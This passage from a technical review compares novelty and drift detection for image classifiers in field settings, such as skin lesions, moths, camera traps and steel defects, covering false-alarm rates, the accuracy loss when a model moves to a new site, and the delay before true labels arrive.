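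These detection rates mean little without the number of good parts flagged, which the tables of results don't include. If the scores followed a bell curve, the threshold would flag about 0.9% of good parts, or 90 a day on a line that makes 10,000. Suppose a new defect affects 10 parts a day and the classifier passes 6 of them. The monitor would catch nearly all 6, but an inspector would have to find them among about 96 flagged parts.

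The real false-alarm rate may well be higher. Banf and Steinhagen used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the scores of "non-defective" training images with those of fresh images of the same type. On the first collection, the two sets of scores differed significantly in all five pairings, with p-values below 0.00002. As in the DriftLens experiments, a window test that used the training images as its baseline would have raised an alarm even though nothing new was present.

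### How these cases differ from laboratory streams

The table compares the main cases. The shares for camera traps are estimates from the accuracy figures that Rastikerdar and colleagues give for known species, new species and all images together.

| Case | How common new categories were | What else changed | Where the true label came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 25% of images, in five broad groups | The country, for some images | Tissue samples, imaging or expert agreement |
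| Fungi | 649 of 1,398 species | The country, for about 1% of observations | Expert checks |
| Panama moths | About 1% of images, from 133 species | The source of the images | Specialists, with DNA for possible new species |
| Camera traps | About 2% to 9% of images | Season, weather and vegetation | Existing labels, with GPT-5 as the teacher |
| Steel | Set by the researchers | Nothing | Known from the start |

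A typical laboratory stream has one new class, which grows until it is common. In the field, many new categories tend to appear with only a few images each. This is a serious problem for methods that need similar images to accumulate. By default, ECSMiner needs more than 50 similar unfamiliar items to detect a new class, and the Panama collection has fewer than two images per species. A window test works better because it can combine the evidence from all the new species, though it can't show how many there are.

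New categories in the field also resemble particular known ones, as scars resemble basal cell carcinoma. In the moth experiments, Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 97.4% on spiders and non-moth insects, but 88.0% on unlisted moths from the region. Laboratory tests reproduce the difficulty of detecting similar categories reasonably well when they use held-out classes from the same collection, but not when they use very different categories.

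Changes of place and season are harder to reproduce. SpeciesNet was 93.7% accurate at the Serengeti sites, which were in its training data, and 69.2% accurate at Nkhotakota, which was not. Every species in the test was on SpeciesNet's list, so new categories caused none of the drop. A monitor moved to a new site could therefore raise an alarm on its first day even if no new species were present.

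Fixed cameras have a similar problem. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 camera traps for at least six months each. Both the backgrounds and the mix of species changed markedly from one period to the next, so a detector's alarm could have either cause. Their main tests use a known list of species and exclude any species with fewer than ten images in a period, so the results don't show whether a detector could tell the two causes apart.

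The wait for a true label depends on the field. In laboratory experiments, the data stream is labelled from the start. Labelling a skin lesion may require a biopsy or months of observation, and a benign lesion may never get either. For a moth, a DNA sequence can suggest a new species long before anyone formally describes it. Scout shortens the wait by using GPT-5 to label images, and in one example the camera recognised a new species six hours after it first appeared. But GPT-5 misidentified 35% to 44% of the images of new species, and a wrong name would lead the system to train on pictures of the wrong animal.

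Correct labels don't guarantee a better classifier either. Jeon and colleagues report that a general biological model averaged 75.8% accuracy on 20 of their cameras without retraining. After ordinary retraining on all the labelled images collected so far, it averaged 53.2% in the following period. The labelled images were few and came mostly from common species. Retraining only a small part of the model and giving rare species more weight raised the average to 82.2%.
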